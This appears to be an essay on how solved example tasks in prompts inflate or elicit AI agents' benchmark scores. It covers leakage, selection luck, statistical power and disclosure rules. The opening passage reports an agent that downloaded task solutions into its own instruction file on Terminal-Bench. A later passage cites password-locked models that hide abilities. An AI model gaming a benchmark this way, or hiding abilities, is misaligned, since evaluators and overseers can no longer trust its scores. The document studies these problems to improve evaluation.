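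Leaderboards have started to make rules about this. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* counts giving an agent task-specific information as cheating. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another company's agent began by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases it downloaded the task's solution into that file. The organisers changed the scores for those attempts to zero. ReGE's plans are also task-specific, although the model works out their contents itself, so its 56.2% needs an explanation if it is listed beside ordinary entries.

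### Did the examples elicit the ability or teach it?

Even a score obtained with a clean pool of examples can be misleading if the deployed agent won't have such a pool. A company that deploys an agent in its own software usually starts with nothing like AppWorld's practice tasks. GPT-4o's zero-shot score of 35.1% may be a better forecast of the agent's performance at first, and its 65.8% score with examples a better forecast later, once the agent has completed many tasks and someone has checked them.

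How far the score falls without the pool of examples depends on how the examples helped the model. People who study hidden abilities tend to think examples bring out what the model could already do. But Verma and colleagues attribute success on ALFWorld to imitation of very similar examples, which suggests that the prompt supplied much of the ability. The same rise in the score is consistent with either explanation.

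Part of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers have no agreed definition. It mentions that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate into Kalamang, a language new to the model, when the prompt contained instructional material. The model learned Kalamang from the prompt, but it already had the ability to learn a language from such material.

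One of the definitions it proposes is that a model f has capability g over a domain A if

f(x) ≈ g(x) for every input x in A

where g is a function that does the task correctly. For an agent with demonstrations, f can stand for the model alone or for the model together with its pool. A score obtained with examples supports a claim about the combination. It supports the same claim about the model alone only if the examples taught it nothing it needed.

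Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns from examples. They deal with fine-tuning, not with examples in a prompt. Their starting point is the model's loss on an example, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits, and it is high when the answer surprises the model. The excess description length of n training examples is

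EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss on new examples after training. The difference measures how much the model has learned that also helps with new examples. If the training answers are random, the model can memorise them, but its loss on new examples stays the same, so the expected EDL is zero.

An invented example shows how this separates the two cases. Both models start with a loss of 10 bits and end with 2 bits after four examples, so comparing the losses before and after doesn't distinguish them. For simplicity, assume that each training example is as hard as the average new one.

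| Number of examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: loss afterwards | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model A: EDL per example | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Model B: loss afterwards | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B: EDL per example | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

Model A already had the skill and only needed to know that it was the one to use. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example can show which kind of answer the task calls for. Model B had to build the skill from several pieces, and each example was more useful once the model had some of those pieces. EDL per example therefore falls from the start when training elicits an ability, but rises at first when training teaches one.

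Donoway and colleagues derive these patterns from simplified models of learning and report the same patterns in experiments with language models of up to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they taught a model multiplication in a different notation before the main training. The model then showed the elicitation pattern on the main task instead of the teaching pattern, and it needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task. The researchers warn that learning the output format can also cause an early fall in EDL per example, so they recommend measuring only the loss on the answer.

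An evaluator could try the same calculation with examples in a prompt, adding them one at a time instead of training on them. This would be awkward for agents because it requires the probabilities the model assigns to whole solutions, which many companies don't provide, and because a task can have many correct trajectories. A prompt may also hold only two or three trajectories, too few to show a trend.

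A transfer test is more practical. The evaluator shows the agent examples that lack something the new task needs, and checks whether the agent can do that part anyway. Fine-tuning experiments provide a precedent. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered the hidden abilities of password-locked models by training them on a few good demonstrations, even when these came from a restricted domain. The demonstrations couldn't have taught the model what it could do in other domains, so it must already have had those abilities.

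AppWorld's Test-C is close to such a test, because better examples raised GPT-4o's score there even though none of them used Amazon or Gmail. The gain may have come from habits that apply throughout AppWorld, such as reading the documentation before calling a command. To check, the evaluator could add a prompt that states these habits in a few sentences, and another whose examples have the right format but scrambled solutions. If either raised the score as much as the real examples did, the agent wouldn't need a pool.

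The database task shows that whether a model was taught something can depend on which attempts are counted. The model found the key unaided in an earlier attempt, and the plan then supplied it for the final one. "Elicited" is therefore the right word for a user who runs the whole procedure, and "taught" for one who receives only the finished plan.

### The best of ten setups

An evaluator who looks for the best examples has to try several sets, and the highest score among them is partly luck. Suppose ten setups each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each one on 100 tasks. The standard error of one score is

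√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or 5 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score should be about

50 + 1.54 × 5 = 57.7%

although no setup is better than any other. There is also about a one-in-four chance that at least one of the ten reaches 60%. If 60% were the threshold for concern, a model with a true success rate of 50% would cross it in a quarter of such searches.

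This assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, evaluators usually run every setup on the same tasks, and a task that is too hard for the model lowers all ten scores together. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two setups, the expected best score is about

50 + 1.54 × 5 × √(1 − ρ)

Suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success under every setup, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average score is still 50%, but the standard deviation between setups is only 3 points because most outcomes are nearly certain. The expected score of the best of ten setups is then about 54.6%. If the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the rest, every setup would score exactly 50%, and searching for the best one would not raise the score.

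Even when the setups share the same 100 tasks, those tasks may happen to be easier than the ones the agent will face later. All ten scores would then be too high, and comparing the setups wouldn't reveal it.

When setups differ in quality, the best score reflects both quality and luck. Yao and colleagues' six prompts for PaLM-540B scored between 48% and 71% on 134 tasks. If the prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the highest and lowest of six scores would differ by about 11 points on average, less than half the observed gap. The choice of examples clearly mattered, but 71% is still likely to be somewhat above the best prompt's true success rate.

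In *ReGE*, the version of the method that scored higher changed from one test to another. One variant, in which the coach writes an explanation and an answer instead of a plan, scored 90.7% with claude-sonnet-5 on 290 BrowseComp-Plus questions, against 88.3% for the main version. With gpt-5.6-luna on 100 questions, the variant scored 80% and the main version 82%. Neither difference is large enough to establish which version is better. Liang and colleagues used the main version for their headline results, so those results don't depend on having picked the higher score in this comparison.

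The error is much larger if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of the setups solved it. Ten independent setups, each with a 50% chance on every task, would together solve 99.9% of the tasks. That score is legitimate for someone who can run all ten and recognise a success, but it is almost useless for judging any one setup.

### Better examples for one model than for its rival

Liang and colleagues also compared gpt-5.6-luna with gpt-5.6-sol, a more expensive model from the same family. On a subset of 468 tasks, luna with ReGE's guidance averaged 67.4%, and sol without guidance averaged 67.0%:

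| Benchmark | Tasks | luna | luna with ReGE | sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44 | 40.9% | 63.6% | 68.2% |
| Spider2-Lite | 68 | 66.2% | 77.9% | 63.2% |
| AndroidWorld | 56 | 50.0% | 48.2% | 57.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 300 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| Average of the four | | 56.8% | 67.4% | 67.0% |

This is useful to somebody choosing what to buy, because guided luna cost $0.21 per task, including the four earlier attempts, and sol cost $0.77. But it doesn't show that the two models are equally capable. Luna had five attempts and sol had one, and Liang and colleagues didn't test sol with guidance. With one unguided attempt each, sol scored about 10 points higher.

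The equal averages also depend heavily on Spider2-Lite, where luna was slightly ahead of sol even without help. On the other three benchmarks, guided luna averaged 63.9% and sol 68.2%. Liang and colleagues also report an even lower cost of $0.034 per task, but it applies only to a user who has already made four attempts at the same task.

Published comparisons often mix setups in this way without disclosure. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results for the nine benchmarks on their leaderboard and found only two on which anybody had tested four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same scaffold. Their leaderboard has since grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are still missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

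A time limit can also cause a large difference between setups. In *Benchmarks as Software*, switching from OpenAI's own coding program to a generic one lowered the success rate of the same OpenAI model by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the generic program had mainly run out of time. Comparing that model in the generic program with a rival in a faster one would have made the OpenAI model look less capable than it was.

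Using the same scaffold for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Liu found that one general-purpose scaffold on the leaderboard often ended TAU-bench conversations without triggering the grader, and those attempts counted as failures. In the published results for that scaffold, GPT-4.1 scored 20% and o4-mini scored 18%. After Liu graded the ungraded attempts, GPT-4.1 scored 27% and o4-mini scored 38%.

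Testing two models with the same setup can favour one of them, even when the setup works correctly. On a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for both families would have given one an advantage. A shared set of demonstrations could also favour one model, since GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the same leaked examples on TAU-bench and scored 29 points apart.

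## How should an evaluator choose, test and report demonstrations?

An evaluator can't avoid choosing demonstrations, because running the model without any is also a choice. The choice distorts the score least if the evaluator makes it on separate tasks and then measures how much difference it made. One way to do this takes five steps:

1. State whose ability the score should estimate, and which solved examples those people would have.
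2. Divide the tasks, by scenario, into a pool, a development set, a comparison set and a final set.
3. Fill the pool with solutions and tune the selector (the program that picks examples) on the development set.
4. Run the model with no examples, a fixed example, random examples and selected examples, all on the comparison set.
5. Freeze the best setup and run it once on the final set.

### Whose ability the score describes

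A company that has just installed an agent needs to know the agent's zero-shot score with the software's manual in the prompt. Once the company has collected checked trajectories, it also needs to know the agent's score with selected examples.

When testing for misuse, the evaluator has to guess what skills, knowledge and resources an attacker would have. AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, their computing resources, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. Subject knowledge probably matters most for demonstrations, because someone who can't tell a good solution from a bad one can't build a pool of good ones unless a program checks them or someone else publishes a pool.

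The evaluator should write these assumptions down before seeing any scores. An evaluator who dislikes the score with good examples can too easily decide afterwards that attackers would not have had them.

### Keeping the pool apart from the test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The Network recommends using two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported score. It calls tuning on the reported tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". The guidance formally excludes agents, though the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them.

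Using demonstrations requires one more set of tasks, to supply the pool. If the evaluator tunes the selector on tasks whose solutions are in the pool, the selector will retrieve each task's own solution and appear to work very well. Excluding that solution isn't enough if the pool still contains solutions to other variants of the same scenario, so the evaluator has to keep all variants of a scenario in the same set.

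On AppWorld, an evaluator could fill the demonstration pool from the 90 training tasks, tune on the 57 development tasks, and split the 56 scenarios of Test-N into 28 for comparing setups and 28 for the final score. The split halves the number of tasks in the comparison, which is a serious drawback on a small benchmark. An evaluator who names the headline setup before running the comparison can skip this split and use all 56 scenarios, because the headline score is no longer inflated by picking whichever setup happened to score best.

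### What each control rules out

Suppose the selected examples give the highest score. Each control tests a different explanation of the gain:

| Control | If selected examples still score higher, the gain isn't only due to |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, with a full list of commands | facts that a manual would supply |
| A fixed example | seeing any solved task, with its format and routine steps |
| The same number of random examples from the same pool | the source, quality or format of the pool's examples |
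| Extra zero-shot attempts at the same token cost | spending more computation |

It's better to try several fixed examples and to draw random ones more than once. Choosing among the extra attempts requires a rule that the intended users could apply, such as a judge model or a test the program has to pass.

None of these controls rules out a leak. If the pool contains a near-copy of a test task, a good selector will find it and a random draw will usually miss it, so a leak also makes selected examples look better than random ones. The evaluator should therefore read the prompts in which the example most resembles the task. Removing the closest matches from the pool and rerunning the test also helps. If the gain disappears, the evaluator still has to read those matches to tell whether they were solutions to the same task or to legitimately related ones.

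### How large a difference the test can detect

Because all the setups run on the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Score each task +1 if only the second setup solved it, −1 if only the first did, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the difference in success rates, δ. If d is the share of tasks on which the setups disagree, the average of the squares is d, so the variance is d − δ², and the standard error of the difference is

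√((d − δ²) / n) ≈ √(d / n)

With n = 168 and d = 0.2, the standard error is 3.5 points when both setups are tested on the same tasks. It would be 5.3 points if they were tested on separate samples of 168 tasks, each with a success rate near 60%. Calculating d requires each setup's result on every task, not just the totals.

A value of 0.2 is realistic. If Gupta and colleagues ran each setup twice, as their figures suggest, the two runs with the same fixed example disagreed on 34 of the 168 tasks (20%), while the two runs with examples chosen as a set disagreed on 15 (9%).

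The usual test counts a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 10 points here. Turned around, the number of tasks needed is

n ≈ 7.8 · d / δ²

| True difference | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 tasks | 160 | 240 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |
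| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |

Gupta and colleagues found that set selection beat ranking by 0.9 points. Confirming that lead would take about 19,000 tasks if the two methods disagreed on a fifth of them (d = 0.2), and AppWorld has only 750. Their 15.2-point gain over the fixed example is easier to confirm, since it would be almost four standard errors if those two setups disagreed on a quarter of the tasks.

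The Network's percentages also have a weakness when the benchmark is small. A quarter of 168 tasks is 42, which would let the evaluator reliably detect only differences of about 19 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set is usually what matters. For a small benchmark, that probably means using more than a quarter of the tasks for the reported score and accepting a less finely tuned selector.

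Running each setup several times and averaging the results also helps, and it is much easier than writing new tasks. Averaging removes the disagreement caused by the model's randomness. It can't remove the disagreement caused by some tasks suiting one setup better, and it doesn't make the sample of tasks more representative.

### Three variants are worth less than three tasks

The formula assumes that each task is independent evidence, but an example that helps with one variant of a scenario will often help with the other two. Success clusters by scenario. GPT-4o solved all three variants in 53.6% of scenarios, but with its success rate of 65.8%, it would have done so in about 28% if the variants were independent.

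What counts for a comparison is ρ, the correlation between variants in the difference between the setups. With m variants per scenario, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

If ρ is 0.5, the factor for three variants is 2. The 168 tasks then give as much information as 84 independent ones, and the smallest difference the test can reliably detect rises from 10 points to about 14. If ρ is 1, the tasks give only as much information as 56 independent ones, one per scenario, and the smallest detectable difference rises to 17 points. Even in that worst case, the 15.2-point gain would be about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

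An evaluator can average the differences within each scenario and treat the 56 averages as the data, which removes the need to estimate ρ.

### Several pools

Adding test tasks doesn't reduce the variation between pools of examples filled by the same procedure. Suppose the true success rate varies between pools with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure, since nobody has measured it well). If the evaluator uses one pool, accounting for this variation raises the standard error of a comparison with a fixed example from 3.5 points to about 4.6. With five pools, the standard error is 3.7 points or less.

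How many pools of demonstrations an evaluator needs to build depends on the claim. A company that will deploy an agent with one particular pool needs to test only that pool. A researcher who recommends a method of building pools needs to test several, because readers will each build their own. For a dangerous ability, the spread between pools matters as well as the average, because an attacker could build several and keep the best.

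### AISI's protocol

AISI's Science of Evaluations team wrote its protocol as a checklist so that results from different teams would be comparable. Before the main experiment, researchers establish a suitable baseline, decide what type of analysis to run, and conduct a pilot study. For demonstrations, the natural baselines are the controls above, and a pilot can estimate d with few runs. Running forty tasks twice will show whether the full comparison has a realistic chance of detecting the expected difference.

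To prevent leakage, the checklist requires researchers to follow the ordinary standards of machine learning, which means keeping test data out of development and dealing properly with differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they test on. AISI's researchers report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat failed approaches.

AISI presents this last rule as a way of sharing knowledge inside the institute, but outside readers also need to know about the failures. Luck alone can lift the best of ten equal setups by several points, so readers can't judge how much of the best score is due to luck unless they know how many setups the evaluator tried. The Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final one. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol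 for registering an evaluation's plan in advance, which would make any change of plan visible.

Some of the work is hard to reduce to rules. AISI's checklist also covers designing prompts, building agent programs and fixing glaring failures, and AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing. METR was franker about its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, calling them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

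Reading trajectories is the best way to judge whether better examples are worth the effort. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by AISI researchers, points out that you can't tell from a pass rate how many more tasks the model would solve with further engineering, or how much each extra unit of effort would add. A demonstration could help a lot when an agent fails because it never finds the right command, but an agent that uses every command correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion probably needs something else.

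### What the EU and the companies require

The European Union's code of practice covers general-purpose AI models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as systematically enhancing a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". In the *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their elicitation must match what relevant misusers could do, as well as the tools and agent programs the model will have in ordinary use.

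The chapter's examples of elicitation include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and test-time computation, but not demonstrations. Still, if a company knows that attackers could get solved examples, a zero-shot test can hardly match what those attackers could do. The code's ways to show that an evaluation is sound include using large enough samples, ensuring statistical power, separating training and test data, and varying the strength of prompts. A comparison like the one above would do all four.

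Signatories also have to report to the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an input means the full prompt, five samples would reveal all of a fixed demonstration but much less about a selector. With two examples per task, they would show at most ten of the 141 trajectories in a pool like Gupta and colleagues', although the AI Office can ask for more samples.

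The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcement by the European Commission.

Anthropic's rules on elicitation have become less specific. To clear a model under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from it. Anthropic also had to consider scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to forecast informally how far improved elicitation would raise the results before the next round of tests. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, has no separate elicitation requirement. Instead, Anthropic commits to publishing regular Risk Reports that document its evaluations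 and their results, and to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk. A Risk Report could cover elicitation in depth, but one that covered it only briefly would also seem to comply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the same principle from another OpenAI policy. This is the correct way to read a low score, but clearing a model also requires an estimate of how far its capability in real use could exceed that score. OpenAI describes its safety margins only as "appropriate". It does report having treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, which is sensible when the gap is unknown.

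### What companies disclose about their examples

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies reported about elicitation for their leading models of that year:

| Model | Elicitation methods reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompts revised after failures, versions trained not to refuse |
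| GPT-5 | repeated attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompting, custom training |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 50 attempts, tools, scaffolding, prompt engineering |
| Models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | none mentioned |

The comparison lists no worked examples for any of the models it covers. They may be included under "prompt engineering", but readers can't tell, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 didn't specify which evaluations used which technique. The comparison covers only models from 2025, so it doesn't show what companies have disclosed since.

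For demonstrations, a useful disclosure would contain:

- how many solved tasks the pool holds, where they came from, and who or what wrote the solutions;
- how many examples went into each prompt, and how the selector chose them;
- the result for every test task, with the identity of the examples shown;
- every setup the evaluator tried, including the ones that did worse.

An evaluator can report most of this in a sentence or two, for example: "GPT-4o completed 35.1% of 168 tasks without examples and 65.8% with two examples. A program chose the examples from 141 of the model's own successes on other scenarios." The per-task results can go in a file. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a general 13-item checklist that journals could require for the rest of the setup.

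A pool of solutions to dangerous tasks is an exception, because publishing it would give attackers the examples whose effect the evaluator wanted to measure. The evaluator can instead publish the description and the scores, and show the trajectories only to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

### What the procedure costs

Gupta and colleagues estimate that each trajectory in the prompt adds 100,000 tokens per task, which comes to about 17 million tokens for a run of Test-N. Testing one fixed example, two random ones and two selected ones therefore adds 84 million tokens, which costs $210 at an illustrative price of $2.50 per million, before any discount for reusing text. Running the random and selected conditions with five different pools instead of one brings the total to about $880.

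Staff time is likely to cost more. The EU code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of systemic risk, including design, debugging and analysis. Demonstrations of expert work are expensive to write, and an agent can produce its own demonstrations only for tasks that have a checker. The Network acknowledges that nobody has settled what evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

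Evaluators should start with the zero-shot run, which is the cheapest, because a model that already scores over the threshold for concern needs no further elicitation. If the model falls short, an evaluator who only has to decide whether it is dangerous should spend the rest of the budget on the strongest examples available. The random control can wait, because its main use is to explain a gain. For a researcher who claims that a new selector works, however, random examples are the one essential control.

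### The case for a standard prompt

The main objection to tuning examples is that it makes scores harder to compare. If every evaluator uses the same prompt, a difference between two models can't come from one team having worked harder on its examples. A standard prompt also gives evaluators less room to search for a flattering result and lets them compare new scores with those from earlier years.

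These are good reasons to keep a standard prompt, but a shared setup can still favour one model, as it did with the web agents. *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* reports the same effect on a test of behaviour, where one scaffold raised one model's score for avoiding flattery and lowered another's. As the Network suggests, evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria, but how strictly they standardise the prompt should depend on what they want to learn. A model's score with a prompt that suits it badly is poor evidence of what it could do with a better one.

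An evaluator can report both a standard score, which shows how models compare under one stated setup, and a best-effort score, which shows how well a capable user could get a model to perform. The difference between them is a lower bound on the elicitation gap, apart from sampling noise. For GPT-4o on Test-N, the standard score could be the 50.6% it reached with the fixed example from AppWorld's developers, and the best-effort score could be the 65.8% it reached with selected examples.

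Best-effort scores can also be used to rank models, but only if each model gets the same source tasks for its pool, the same number of setups to try and the same budget. It is less clear whether the models should also share one pool. Sharing removes a source of variation, but it may favour the model that wrote the trajectories. Letting each model fill its own pool is closer to what users would do, though a weak model will then have fewer examples to learn from. If the ranking changes between the two arrangements, the evaluator should report that.
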